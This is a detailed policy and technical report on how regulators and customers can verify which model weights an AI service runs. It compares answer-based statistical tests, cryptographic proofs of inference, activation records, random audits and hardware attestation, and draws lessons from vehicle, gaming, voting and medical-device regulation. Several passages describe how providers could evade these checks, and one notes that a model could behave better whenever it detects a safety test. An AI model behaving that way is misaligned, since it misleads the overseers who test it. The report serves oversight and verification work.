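They can also estimate what share of requests a substitute model answers. In simulations where the true share was half, the typical error was about 6 percentage points with 250 requests and under 2 points with 2,500. The estimate assumes that the choice of model doesn't depend on the question. It could work for a host that switches models when busy, but not for Fable 5, whose safety classifiers would never send Opus a request to pick a colour.

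*AgentProv* (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents, by comparing how often two services choose each available tool in the same situation.

| Test | What the auditor needs | Queries to the service | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Text answers from the service and a reference | 250 | Median 77.4% for quantized or watermarked models | 5% target; 8–14% in Zhu and colleagues' checks |
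| Zhu and colleagues | Text answers and weights to run locally | 100 | 39–64% for 4-bit copies, 5–13% for 8-bit | 5% target; 6–9% measured |
| Chauvin and colleagues | Log-probabilities from two periods | 20 | A changed model scores higher 91.5% of the time | Depends on the cutoff; unknown for live services |
| Bruckner | One-word answers and a trusted endpoint | About 120 for the short version | 89.4% with the short version, 92.7% with the full one | 10.6% and 7.3% |
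| Miao and colleagues | Short answers and a trusted endpoint | 250 | Over 99.5% correct decisions for four models | 5% target |

### Differences at commercial hosts

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models. An endpoint passed if its answers matched those produced by Meta's weights at either full or 16-bit precision. Eleven of the 31 failed, whereas less than one failure would be expected by chance at the test's 1% false-alarm rate. Perplexity failed every test, and the answers from its version of Llama 3 8B differed from those produced by Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did.

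Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test. The paper discloses the connection and states that none of the companies saw the results before publication. Anyone can repeat the audit with the published software, and each test cost less than a dollar.

Zhu and colleagues later tested four hosted models and found clear deviations in two, Llama 3.2 3B at Nebius and at Novita. Bruckner compared the same model at different hosts in 34 pairings. In ten of these, the distance between the hosts was above a cutoff that 95% of pairs of different models also exceed. Bruckner's claim that these hosts differ "more than two distinct models typically do" overstates the result, because a typical pair of different models is well above the cutoff. The comparison also doesn't show which host departed from the original.

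Bruckner also found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer marketed as its own model, gave almost the same answers as an open-weight Qwen model. The distance between the two models' answers was 0.141, compared with a typical distance of 0.140 between two batches of answers from a single model. Bruckner treats such findings as statistical observations and does not allege fraud. A regulator could still use such findings to check a developer's declared dependencies.

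The fingerprints are less reliable for tracing ancestry, because heavy post-training can hide it. The fingerprint of one NVIDIA model derived from Llama 3.3 was closer to those of Qwen's models than to any Llama model's.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025 to detect changes. They found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months, and 34 of these were in open-weight models. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which gives some support to the company's promise to keep snapshots fixed.

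Nobody has confirmed what happened in the 37 cases. Chauvin and colleagues asked several providers about early examples. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

Unofficial resellers may be worse. Miao and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of such services, *Real Money, Fake Models*, which found deceptive claims about models "at a meaningful scale". A developer's filing can help a reseller's customers only if those customers can also show that the reseller is using the developer's model.

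### Why a failed test may not mean different weights

When Zhu and colleagues first applied the MMD test to a Mistral model at Hugging Face, the service failed every time because a space was missing at the start of each answer. Once they put the space back, it failed only 21% of the time.

Small changes in settings can have the same effect. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same but added instructions, such as answering in lowercase or in JSON, a standard data format. DeepSeek Flash then failed at least 99% of audits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was steadier and passed at least 69% of audits after minor changes such as a neutral system prompt. These tests are therefore easier to interpret on an API, where the auditor controls most of the settings, than on a chatbot, where the company may edit the system prompt at any time.

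Even a real change of weights might not require a new filing in the EU or California. California's test is whether the modification is substantial, and a statistical distance is a poor measure of that. Gao and colleagues found that the MMD between pairs of endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference between their scores on a coding test.

Zhou and colleagues define an honest service as one that bills correctly and whose answers stay within a set distance, ε, of the contracted model's answers. Regulators could write a similar tolerance into a rule, but they would have to choose the distance measure, the prompts and the value of ε. A tolerance based on Wikipedia excerpts could allow a large change in a model's ability to find software vulnerabilities.

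Passing a test is also weak evidence that the weights are the same. Gao and colleagues' fine-tuning results suggest that ordinary retraining often affects answers on unrelated subjects, which helps an auditor detect it. But a small adapter that changed only how A-1 handled questions about pathogens might not change its answers to unrelated test questions, such as what its favourite colours are.

### Closed models have no public reference

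Anyone can generate reference answers from an open model using the developer's published files. With a closed model, the public can usually get answers only through a service the developer controls. An auditor can test a reseller against the developer's API, as Miao and colleagues did, but this comparison can't show that the API itself runs the weights in the developer's filing.

If the developer had replaced A-1's weights before anyone collected reference answers, the API and an honest reseller would both serve the new weights, so the reseller would pass. A customer who had saved enough answers from before the change could use them to show that A-1 had changed, but not whether the filing covered the old or the new version.

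Log-probability tracking has the same limitation. It can detect very small changes between two dates, but its baseline is whatever model the service was running on the first date, which may not be the declared model.

### When the regulator has its own reference

A regulator could close this gap by having the reference answers generated from the weights identified in the filing. An inspector at the developer's site could hash the weight files, check the hashes against the filing, then load the weights and generate the answers. The regulator could then compare these answers with those from the public service. The inspector would also need to match the rest of the service's configuration, or a service running the declared model might fail the test.

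If the regulator had continuing access to the weights, it could write new prompts for every audit and use Zhu and colleagues' test on a closed model. Model A's weights take up 2 terabytes, so running it would require at least 25 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. It would therefore be simpler to run the model on the developer's hardware under supervision than to keep a copy at the regulator's office.

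Stored answers are much cheaper. Miao and colleagues collected 5,000 per model, at a cost of less than a dollar for each model they priced, and the answers would remain available after the developer retired that version. But the regulator could only reuse the original prompts, and a provider that recognises them can treat them differently from ordinary queries. The regulator should therefore collect answers to many more prompts than it needs for one audit and keep the prompts secret. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stronger version in which an auditor registers models before deployment, but the provider has to participate.

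For Model A, the regulator could collect separate reference answers for the release weights, the 8-bit copy and each update, and store each set with the matching hash. When it later tested A-1, it could calculate which set best explained the new answers. In simulations with 15 candidates, Miao and colleagues identified the right model 98% of the time with 25 requests. Four closely related versions of one model would be much harder to tell apart, so the regulator would have to measure the method's accuracy on them before using the result as evidence.

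A rough test would still help the regulator decide when to ask questions. If A-1's answers in July no longer matched the reference from its release, the regulator could ask for the log of weight hashes recorded under that name. An entry for the June update would probably explain the difference. If the log showed no new weights, the developer would have to find another cause, such as a changed system prompt or a faulty server.

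## Proofs and hardware attestation from the provider

Even a complete log is only the provider's own account of what its servers ran. To support that account, the provider can attach evidence to individual answers: a cryptographic proof, a compact record of the model's internal calculations, or a statement signed by the chip that ran the model.

Developers have their own reason to prove which version of a model is running. *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research group FAR.AI, says such evidence would also help them detect tampering by insiders, and describes proving the version as "technically tractable with current methods".

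### Commit, record, serve, prove

The methods differ in detail, but most follow the same pattern:

1. The provider commits to the weights.
2. The regulator records the commitment in the filing, next to the weight hashes.
3. The provider answers requests and saves whatever a later check will need.
4. The provider proves that a particular answer came from the committed weights, and a verifier checks the proof against the recorded commitment.

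The verifier should never get the commitment from the server it is checking, because the server could supply a commitment to any model. Solberg therefore has verifiers get it from a public registry, but they could also get it from a regulator's files.

A proof system's commitment has a special structure, so it won't equal the ordinary hash in a filing even when both are computed from the same weights. Anyone can download an open model's files and compute both values. If the model is closed, an inspector would have to check the archived files against the filed hash and then watch the developer compute the commitment from those files. In one system, that computation takes about 39 minutes for a model with 400 billion parameters, so an inspector could watch it in a single visit.

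### How a proof of inference works

Inference means running a trained model to get an answer. A proof of inference lets a verifier check, without repeating the calculation, that particular weights and a particular prompt gave a particular answer.

The basic idea is easiest to see with one matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of a language model's work. Suppose a provider claims that C = AB, where all three matrices have n rows and n columns. Recomputing the product in the usual way takes n³ multiplications. But the verifier can wait until it has C, pick a random vector r, and check whether

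A(Br) = Cr

This takes 3n² multiplications, which for n = 5,000 is 75 million instead of 125 billion. If C is wrong anywhere, a random r from a large enough range will almost certainly expose the error.

In this simple version, the verifier still needs A and B, one of which contains the weights. In a full proof system, the provider commits to the weights and the intermediate results, and the verifier checks the relations between them at random points, so it never needs the whole matrices. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing about the weights.

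These systems usually work with whole numbers, so the provider has to convert the model to integer arithmetic first and register the converted copy as a separate variant.

### Proof times, and a misreading of them

zkLLM, published in 2024, proves inference for models with up to 13 billion parameters. According to Solberg, its largest reported proof took 803 seconds and covered 2,048 tokens, after a one-time commitment to the model that took 986 seconds.

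Other papers make such proofs look thousands of times slower. *TopLoc* (2025), which proposes a method that needs less computation, estimates that a reply of 2,000 tokens would take about 23 days to prove and 18 days to validate. These figures are almost exactly 2,000 times zkLLM's 986-second commitment and 803-second proof, so the estimate seems to treat a one-time commitment and a proof for a whole sequence as times per token. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) also puts proof times at hundreds to thousands of seconds per token. But once a reply exists, the model can process all its tokens in one pass, so a single proof can cover the whole reply.

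Solberg's own system, Sable, works this way. Its proof covers every token, the random choices among possible tokens, and the point where the reply stopped. The client contributes a random number that fixes those choices, so the provider can't try several and keep the answer it prefers. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 4,096 tokens, generating the proof took 92.5 seconds on one GPU, about 50 times as long as inference, and cost 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. The proof was 135 MiB, and checking it took 19 seconds on one processor core.

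Sable is only suitable for open weights, because each proof reveals a small part of the committed values. Someone who collected about 19,000 proofs could recover all the weights. The client must also see everything the model received, including any system prompt, so a company that keeps its system prompt secret couldn't give customers proofs they could check.

### FlashProve and closed weights

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents the company's FlashProve as a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it, without revealing the weights. Anthropic tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token.

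Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second on one H100, a widely used NVIDIA GPU. Each proof is about 19 MB, and a client can check it in 17 seconds without a GPU. Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

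| System | Parameters used per token | Tokens | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 2,048 | 803 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | 32.5 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | About 16 billion | 24 requests of 1,024 | 223 seconds | Yes |

The systems ran on different GPUs and prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the model's most likely continuation of the text before it. An optional setting checks every token in a reply, but against a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check the random choices used to pick tokens, and a proof still passes if the provider cuts a reply short.

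The looser standard allows an honest provider to pass while serving the 16-bit model. Solberg notes that FlashProve's integer version of Maverick differs from the 16-bit model on the most likely next token at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. Assuming the differences are independent, if a verifier insisted on an exact match, fewer than one in 1,000 of an honest provider's 100-token replies would pass even at the lower rate. The provider could avoid this by serving the integer version to customers, but would then have to accept any loss of quality.

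*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives a limit of 1,024 tokens per request, far fewer than many customers send. A provider can also use each commitment for only about 16 million requests, because further reuse could expose the hidden weights. A popular service that proved every answer would reach that limit quickly, and each new commitment to the same weights would need its own entry in the filing.

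Errors in the software could also undermine the guarantee. Anthropic's team proved in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, that the protocol is secure, but the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all describe the same system. The team also wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean, which agreed with the regular verifier on every test proof. A regulator could use the slow verifier for disputed cases.

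In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026), an independent researcher, is trying to remove the need for integer serving by proving answers produced with ordinary number formats and sampling, while keeping hidden prompts secret. The largest complete demonstration so far took 450 seconds on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and part of the zero-knowledge argument for it is unfinished.

### Records of activations

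If the verifier has a copy of the weights, the provider can supply evidence that requires far fewer resources. As a model processes text, each layer produces intermediate values called activations. *TOPLOC* has the provider record the largest activations near the end of the model and their positions. This takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 KB for a 1,000-token reply. The verifier runs the same text through its own copy and compares the values, allowing for rounding.

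In the paper's tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or number format, with no false alarms. Liu puts its overhead at about 8%. Checking a reply is faster than generating it, because the verifier can process all the tokens at once.

However, Rinberg and colleagues point out that a match shows only that the text and the record are consistent with the model. Another model could have written the text, and the provider could then have run it through the declared model to get a matching record.

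A related method, Token-DiFR, also checks the choice of each token. The provider and verifier use the same random seed, so the verifier can work out which token the declared model should have picked. Rinberg and colleagues report that Token-DiFR can tell a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. The provider needn't send extra data, but the verifier again needs the weights. For a closed model, the regulator could run either check on the developer's hardware under supervision.

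### Committed feature traces

Liu's method is meant to catch a provider that runs the declared model only when a verifier asks. For each token, the provider uses a published tool called a sparse autoencoder to break one layer's activations into features. It keeps the 32 strongest, puts the records for the whole reply into a Merkle tree, and publishes the root with the answer. The verifier chooses which tokens to inspect only after the root is published, then compares their features with reference values for the declared model.

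Liu tested this method on three models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, and it rejected all 17 substitutes. It added at most 2.1% to the computing time when the server handled 32 requests together, and 18.5% for a single request.

Liu used the highest score from 112 honest runs to set the threshold for the main test model. With that many runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.6%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a regulator checking 1,000 honest answers might have to investigate about 26 of them needlessly.

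A provider could get around the check by running both models, sending customers one model's answer and recording the other's features. That would remove any saving from a cheap substitute, but a developer with another reason to hide a change might accept the cost. Liu also doesn't claim that the method can detect a fully retrained model, so it may be unable to tell A-1's June weights from its August weights.

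### Random audits

Proving every answer would multiply a provider's costs, but a regulator doesn't need every answer. In Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, an auditor poses as an ordinary customer and asks for proof only after receiving the answer:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the full-precision model.
2. For every request, it commits to the scores (logits) that the served model gave to the possible next tokens.
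3. The auditor picks some of its own requests and demands a proof for each.
4. The provider proves how far the served scores were from those the committed model would have produced for the same tokens.
5. The auditor looks at these distances over many requests. Ordinary rounding produces a small, stable spread, while a different model or a lower precision produces larger distances.

Because the proof is about a distance, the provider can keep serving with ordinary arithmetic. Recording the scores reduces the number of requests the provider can serve by about 1%.

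The number of audits needed is

N = ln η / ln(1 − αd)

where α is the share of requests the provider handles dishonestly, d is the chance that a check exposes one of them, and η is the acceptable risk of missing the problem altogether. Guo and colleagues give an example with a very weak check that exposes only 1% of dishonest answers and never flags an honest one. If the provider cheats on 10% of requests, about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of catching it.

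If a check exposed every dishonest answer, 29 audits would be enough. In Solberg's comparison, FlashProve takes 0.56 trillionths of a second per parameter per token. If proving time grew in proportion, a 1,024-token proof for Model A, which has a trillion parameters, would take almost ten minutes on one H100, and all 29 would take less than five hours. This estimate is rough, and FlashProve's default one-token check would miss some substitutes. Still, the estimate suggests that audits of closed frontier models are much closer to practical than proofs for every customer.

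The assumptions about the provider matter more than the amount of computation. Guo and colleagues assume that the provider cheats to save money or overcharge, does so on at least 10% of requests, and can't recognise the auditor. A regulator may be looking for something much rarer, such as Fable 5's original hidden safeguard, which Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Random sampling would need about 10,000 perfect checks to have a 95% chance of finding a change that rare, and about a million with the weak check. The safeguard was aimed at particular topics, so an auditor would do better to send requests on those topics than to sample at random.

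### Hardware attestation

With remote attestation, the evidence comes from the machine that runs the model. A typical arrangement works as follows:

1. The chip maker gives each processor a unique secret key and a certificate that vouches for it.
2. As the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it and stores the results, called measurements, where later software can't erase them.
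3. The serving program hashes the weight files as it loads them and adds the result to the measurements.
4. A verifier sends a random number, and the processor signs it together with the measurements. The random number prevents the provider from replaying an old statement.
5. The verifier checks the signature and certificate, and compares the weight hash with the one in the filing.

The third step doesn't happen automatically. NVIDIA's GPU attestation covers the chip's identity, firmware and settings, but not which model is in its memory. The weight hash comes from the serving program, so someone has to inspect that program to confirm that it loads the same weights it hashes. A program could hash the filed weights and then load others, and the chip would still correctly report that the program was running.

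The verifier also needs to know that the answer it received came from the attested machine, because a provider could attest one server and send customers to another. The usual solution is for the program to create a key inside the protected environment, include it in the signed statement, and then sign every answer with it.

NVIDIA first offered this protection on the H100, combined with security features in Intel and AMD processors. Its newer Blackwell chips can also encrypt traffic between GPUs, which matters because a frontier model is too large for one GPU. Guo and colleagues cite a performance loss of about 20% on the H100. They also warn that large-scale adoption would require costly redesign at companies that use other chips, such as Google's TPUs or Amazon's Inferentia.

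Large companies already run services like this. Apple's Private Cloud Compute has handled some requests from Apple devices since 2024, and the devices send data only to servers whose software appears in a public log. In November 2025, Google announced Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models on TPUs in an attested environment. Both companies want to assure users that the company can't read their data. Neither uses its system to link weights to a regulatory filing, but adding a weight hash to the measurements would take little work compared with building the rest of the system.

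The main weakness is that the provider owns the machines. Attestation usually protects a cloud customer's data from the cloud company's staff and software, and chip makers have generally not promised protection against someone who can open the server. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed that a person with physical access could extract attestation keys from current Intel and AMD server processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. With those keys, an attacker could also defeat the protection on NVIDIA GPUs. A regulator relying on attestation would therefore want to inspect the machines periodically and need a list of withdrawn keys.

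Hardware attestation and random audits work well together. Guo and colleagues note that a protected chip can do the proving step in place of a zero-knowledge proof, at close to normal speed. A developer could then serve its customers on any chips and keep a few attested machines for audited requests. The regulator could inspect those machines far more thoroughly than an entire data centre.

### When a certified test result doesn't hold

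Developers can also use zero-knowledge proofs to certify a committed model's test results. Luck and colleagues found that such certificates can be correct and still misleading. In one experiment, a model had a proven score of over 99% on the audit data but scored under 30% on new data of the same kind.

The cryptography worked as intended, and the audited model was the one the provider would deploy, but its result on one fixed dataset did not carry over to new data. A provider that knows even part of the audit data before it finalises the model can prepare a model that does well on that data alone. Simple statistical comparisons of the training and audit data didn't reveal the problem. Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published certification methods and found six at least partly vulnerable, often because the methods relied on public test sets.

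Their repair mainly changes the order of the steps. The provider commits to the model and its training data before the auditor draws test data that is independent of both. The auditor can't reuse test data once the provider has learned much of it, so each new audit needs fresh samples.

The regulator should record the hash of Model A's release weights before it reveals any test questions. If the developer retrains the model in June, the retrained model may have learned from the questions used at release, so the regulator needs new questions to test it. A dated log of the hashes would show whether the developer fixed the weights before the regulator revealed the test.

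### From the commitment back to the filing

A proof of inference links an answer to a commitment, but only the filing links that commitment to the declared training. Suppose a customer gets an answer from A-1 in September with a valid proof for e853…, the register's entry for the August weights. The customer knows which weights produced the answer, but would still need the training records to check the declared compute and data.

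Proofs would be very useful for finding weights that no filing covers. If the developer had never registered the August weights, it couldn't prove that the September answer came from any registered set. Proofs would also identify the exact version used when Fable 5 routes a request to an Opus model, because the provider would need to prove the answer against that model's commitment.

Providers have little legal reason to offer any of this yet. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and regulations and found that none covers the customer's side of whether a provider runs the model it sold. For a closed frontier model, the most practical arrangement now is probably to commit to every set of weights, serve customers as usual, and check a random sample of answers on attested machines that the regulator has inspected.

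| Method | What the verifier has to trust | Cost to the provider | Readiness at frontier scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | The cryptography, the verification software and the registry | 41–50 times the inference time on its main test model | Demonstrated on open models of about 32 billion parameters |
| FlashProve | The same, plus a supervised commitment for closed weights | 72–94 times normal GPU time | Prototype on a 400-billion-parameter model, up to 1,024 tokens |
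| *TOPLOC* | That the declared model wrote the text as well as the record | About 8% | Usable where the verifier can run the weights |
| Liu's feature traces | The statistical threshold, and that the provider doesn't run two models | Up to 2.1% at 32 requests together | Tested up to 9 billion parameters |
| *IMMACULATE* | That the provider can't recognise auditors and cheats often enough to be caught | About 1%, plus proofs for audited requests | Prototype on common serving software |
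| Hardware attestation | The chip maker, intact hardware and an inspected serving program | About 20% on the H100 | In commercial use for privacy, but not for filings |

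## Filings that name exact software: other industries and proposals for AI

Regulators in several other industries already use identifiers calculated from the software itself, which most AI filings lack. An inspector can compare such an identifier with the software in the machine. These checks have failed in ways that an AI regulator could avoid.

### Engine software in California

Most older cars in California need a periodic emissions inspection called a Smog Check. Since July 2021 it has included a check for illegally modified engine software, according to the California Bureau of Automotive Repair's *On-Board Diagnostic Test Reference* (2015). The car's engine computer reports two values through the diagnostic port. The bureau's *Cal ID and CVN Detect Programming Modifications* describes the calibration ID (Cal ID) as the manufacturer's name for the program and the calibration verification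 number (CVN) as a code calculated from it. If someone retunes the engine for more power, the Cal ID can stay the same, but the CVN changes.

Carmakers have to give California the valid pairs of calibration ID (Cal ID) and calibration verification number (CVN), and the inspection system compares each car's values with them. A car with unapproved software fails, and its owner must restore an approved version before a retest. Official updates also change the CVN, so the state has to keep its list current. *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 2196.3* provides for the same comparison in heavy vehicles.

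The check has had practical problems. Some 2018 Chevrolet Equinox and Traverse cars report the wrong CVN and need a recall repair before they can pass. Cars from 2026 and 2027 use a newer protocol that inspection stations' current readers can't read, so the state skips the whole diagnostic test for them until it certifies new readers. This matters little so far because most cars that new don't need a Smog Check yet.

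A more serious weakness is that the engine computer calculates its own CVN, so a modified program could report the original number. A correct CVN also wouldn't have exposed Volkswagen's emissions fraud, which became public in 2015. The software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they were running was installed by the manufacturer, so its CVN would have matched. Similarly, a hash in an AI filing wouldn't reveal that a model behaved better whenever it detected a safety test.

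### Software updates under UN Regulation 156

UN Regulation 156 covers software updates to cars, trucks, trailers and farm vehicles. It is part of a type approval system, in which a manufacturer gets one approval for a vehicle design instead of one for each vehicle. The regulation (UN, 2021) defines an identifier called the RXSWIN for the software relevant to a particular approval. The X stands for the regulation number, so R79SWIN would identify the software relevant to Regulation 79, on steering.

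When a manufacturer updates the steering software, it has to:

1. assess and record whether the update affects the approval, and whether the old test results still cover the vehicle;
2. change the RXSWIN if the update leads to a new or extended approval;
3. enter the software versions before and after the update in an auditable register, with "integrity validation data" such as hashes;
4. list the vehicles that will receive the update and confirm that it is compatible with them;
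5. make sure that users can learn the update's purpose and effects before it runs.

A minor fix therefore adds new hashes to the register but doesn't change the RXSWIN. Anyone with suitable equipment can read the RXSWIN from the vehicle's diagnostic port. If the manufacturer doesn't store it there, the vehicle must show its software versions instead, and the manufacturer must declare those versions to the approval authority.

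The hashes normally stay with the manufacturer. The application form in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) has fields for how the manufacturer secures updates and protects the RXSWIN, but none for hashes. The authority can demand the register, for instance during a recall. It also tests a sample vehicle and assesses the manufacturer's update procedures, which it certifies for up to three years. The British authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, calls this approach "audit based" in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* and says it includes interviews.

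Dividing responsibility between authorities has been the weak point so far. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a German proposal that followed a case in which one authority certified a manufacturer's procedures and another approved the vehicle. This split caused problems with assessment and enforcement, and Germany wants a single authority to do both jobs. According to a British response, this would have "huge consequences" for manufacturers that use several authorities. AI regulators could face a similar problem if one agency held the hashes and another investigated incidents.

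### Slot machines

A slot machine manufacturer submits its software to a state laboratory or an independent one, such as Gaming Laboratories International (GLI). The approval lists each program's version and signature, which in this industry usually means a hash. An inspector on the casino floor can calculate the signature of the program in a machine and compare it with the approved one. A changed program has a new signature and needs its own approval. If a regulator revokes an old version's approval, casinos have to replace that version.

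GLI's standard for gaming devices requires a way to check the software in a machine without relying on that software. This is a better design than California's because a rigged program can't pass by reporting the approved value.

Signature checks still depend on honest inspectors and equipment that nobody has tampered with. In the early 1990s Ron Harris, an engineer at Nevada's Gaming Control Board, altered his testing unit so that it secretly reprogrammed the machines he inspected to pay a jackpot after a particular sequence of inputs. The checks also can't detect faults in approved software. In 2009 two men won large sums by exploiting such a fault in a popular video poker machine, whose signatures would have matched.

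### Voting systems

The US Election Assistance Commission (EAC) certifies voting systems after an accredited laboratory has tested them. The laboratory first makes what the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *What is a trusted build and why is it used?* calls a trusted build:

1. The manufacturer supplies its source code, the human-readable form of the program, and the laboratory reviews it.
2. The laboratory erases a computer completely, loads the code and uses hashes to confirm that it is the code it reviewed.
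3. It converts the code into the program that the machines will run, and hashes the result.
4. It installs the program on the voting equipment, hashes every file and tests that configuration.

The laboratory's test results and hashes therefore describe the same build. AI developers often can't show that outside test results apply to the released model, because the testers may have worked with an earlier checkpoint.

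Training slides from the Texas Secretary of State show the trusted hashes passing from the laboratory to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission (EAC), then to the state and then to the counties, which compare them with the hashes from their own equipment. The EAC's *Hash Verification Project Report* (2026) describes a check in Cochise County, Arizona, in September 2025. County staff checked 35 devices, including all 23 polling-place scanners, while federal staff watched. The manufacturer, ES&S, trained the county's staff but didn't touch the equipment. Every hash matched. The EAC can conduct such reviews only if state or local authorities invite or permit them.

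If an update doesn't materially alter how a certified system works, the manufacturer can submit an engineering change order, which needs the laboratory's endorsement and the EAC's approval. States may examine these changes more closely. In a report published by the Texas Secretary of State, an examiner agreed that one change order, ECO 1167, deserved the full examination normally reserved for a new version of a system, and stressed the importance of hash validation.

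Mechler (2020), in *Voting System Examination of Election Systems & Software EVS 6.1.1.0*, examined an ES&S system for Texas. Zero Day's *Voting's Hash Problem* reports that Mechler once forgot to load the trusted hash before running the check. The comparison program produced an error, but the ES&S script that displayed the result reported a match. The same thing happened on every ES&S model he tested. Mechler wrote that the script should have checked that both files existed, "failing loudly if either does not exist".

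There were also real mismatches, which ES&S had told counties to ignore. The company blamed a small image file containing a copyright date, and the federal testing laboratories agreed that it was harmless. But a state official pointed out that counties couldn't tell an expected mismatch from a malicious one. If ES&S had registered the file's old and new hashes as approved alternatives, counties would not have seen a mismatch.

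In *Voting Machine Hashcode Testing*, Appel and Greenhalgh add that ES&S told technicians to create reference hashes from the first installation, so later checks could show only whether the software had changed since then. They also warn that hacked software can report the expected hash, and recommend random audits of paper ballots, which don't depend on the software. For AI, the nearest equivalent to these audits is testing a service's answers from outside.

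A newer design makes the machine's report harder to forge. In VotingWorks' *Signed Hash Validation*, the voting machine uses a key held in a security chip to sign its system hash, its software version and the time, then displays the result as a QR code. This is a small-scale form of remote attestation. The page that checks the code belongs to VotingWorks, so officials who wanted an independent check would need to run their own verifier.

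### Medical devices with an approved plan for changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers manufacturers of AI-based medical devices a different option, called a predetermined change control plan. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, describe its two main parts: the changes a manufacturer expects to make to the model, and the methods it will use to keep the device safe and effective as the model changes. The manufacturer also monitors the device's performance in real use. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each one.

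A plan for Model A could allow 8-bit conversion with a named tool. It could also allow monthly post-training that adds at most 2% to the compute total, as long as A-1's score on a fixed set of cyberattack tests rises by no more than an agreed amount. The June update adds 19%, so it would need a separate review.

Such plans suit a device that looks for one disease in one type of scan. They would be much harder to write for a general-purpose model, because nobody can list every ability that further training might change. The plans also don't identify files. US labelling rules identify stand-alone medical software by its version number, so an investigator would still need the manufacturer's records to learn which weights a version contained.

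### What carries over to AI

The most useful idea for AI comes from Regulation 156, which gives the approval and the software separate identifiers. Model A could have a filing number with a list of weight hashes under it. The number would change only when the developer has a new legal duty or must file a new report. The June update would only add a hash. The August update would add a hash and change the number, because A-1 would then be above California's compute threshold.

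The record-keeping rules would also be easy to apply to AI. Under Regulation 156, manufacturers and authorities must keep the approval documents for at least ten years after production of the vehicle type ends. The AI Act's ten-year period starts on the day a model is first placed on the market. It could instead start on the last day the developer serves the model.

The trusted build is harder to adapt to AI. A laboratory can rebuild voting software from its source code, but it can't retrain a frontier model to see whether the same weights come out. The nearest substitute is to keep a chain of training checkpoints and re-run a few of the segments between them. A laboratory can also learn a lot about what a program will do by reviewing its source code, but nobody can read a trillion weights in the same way.

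Physical inspection is another difficulty. County staff can plug a drive into a ballot scanner, and a mechanic can read a car's diagnostic port, but customers have no such access to the servers behind A-1. Even an inspector inside the data centre would need something like hardware attestation to confirm which weights were in use.

AI models also change much faster than voting systems. In November 2022, the EAC certified the voting system that Cochise County was still using almost three years later. OpenAI replaced its July version of GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT within weeks. At that pace, a regulator that had to approve every version in advance would either delay improvements or approve them without looking closely.

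A ballot scanner runs one build at a time, so a hash taken on election day identifies the software that counts the votes. A-1 is a hosted model that runs on many servers, some with the 8-bit copy and some with other weights, so two requests a second apart may go to different versions. The register therefore needs dates and server logs as well as hashes for hosted models.

### Registries, governance records and disclosure thresholds

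In *AI Model Registries* (2024), McKernon, Glasser and colleagues propose national registries of frontier models. Developers would register information such as a model's architecture, its size, and the compute and data used to train it. Registration would be enforced mainly by a rule that other companies may use only registered models, with fines as a second option.

That rule would work much better with hashes. A cloud company could hash the weights a customer wanted to run and refuse any that weren't in the registry. Changing one weight would get a model past a ban on particular hashes, but not past a list of permitted ones. But honest customers would also have to register every quantized or fine-tuned copy.

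Reilly's draft for the IETF is aimed at organisations that deploy AI systems, not only at those that train them. It defines five types of record:

| Record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| AI System Record | The system's purpose, operator, model, hosting, data and human oversight |
| Governance Event Record | A revision, evaluation, incident, suspension or retirement |
| Register Completeness Attestation | A signed statement of which systems the register covers |
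| Erasure Record | Evidence that the operator destroyed the information needed to reveal a field |
| Selective Disclosure Response | Chosen fields, opened for one named recipient |

With the last of these, a hospital could show a regulator which evaluations it relied on without revealing the rest of its record. But the draft's fields for an AI system don't include training compute or a parent checkpoint. Its fields for evaluations include dates and hashes of the reports, but not hashes of the weights that the evaluators tested. A company could therefore prove that it had a particular report on file even if the report described an older version of the model. The draft would be more useful if it required a weight hash for both the system and each evaluation.

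Ferrario and Hatherley worry about cases in which an expert can't explain why an updated system gives a different answer to the same input. A doctor may have learned when to trust a diagnostic tool, for example, and that experience may be misleading after an update. They propose telling users only about changes above a threshold, which could differ between groups of users, because announcing every change would overload them.

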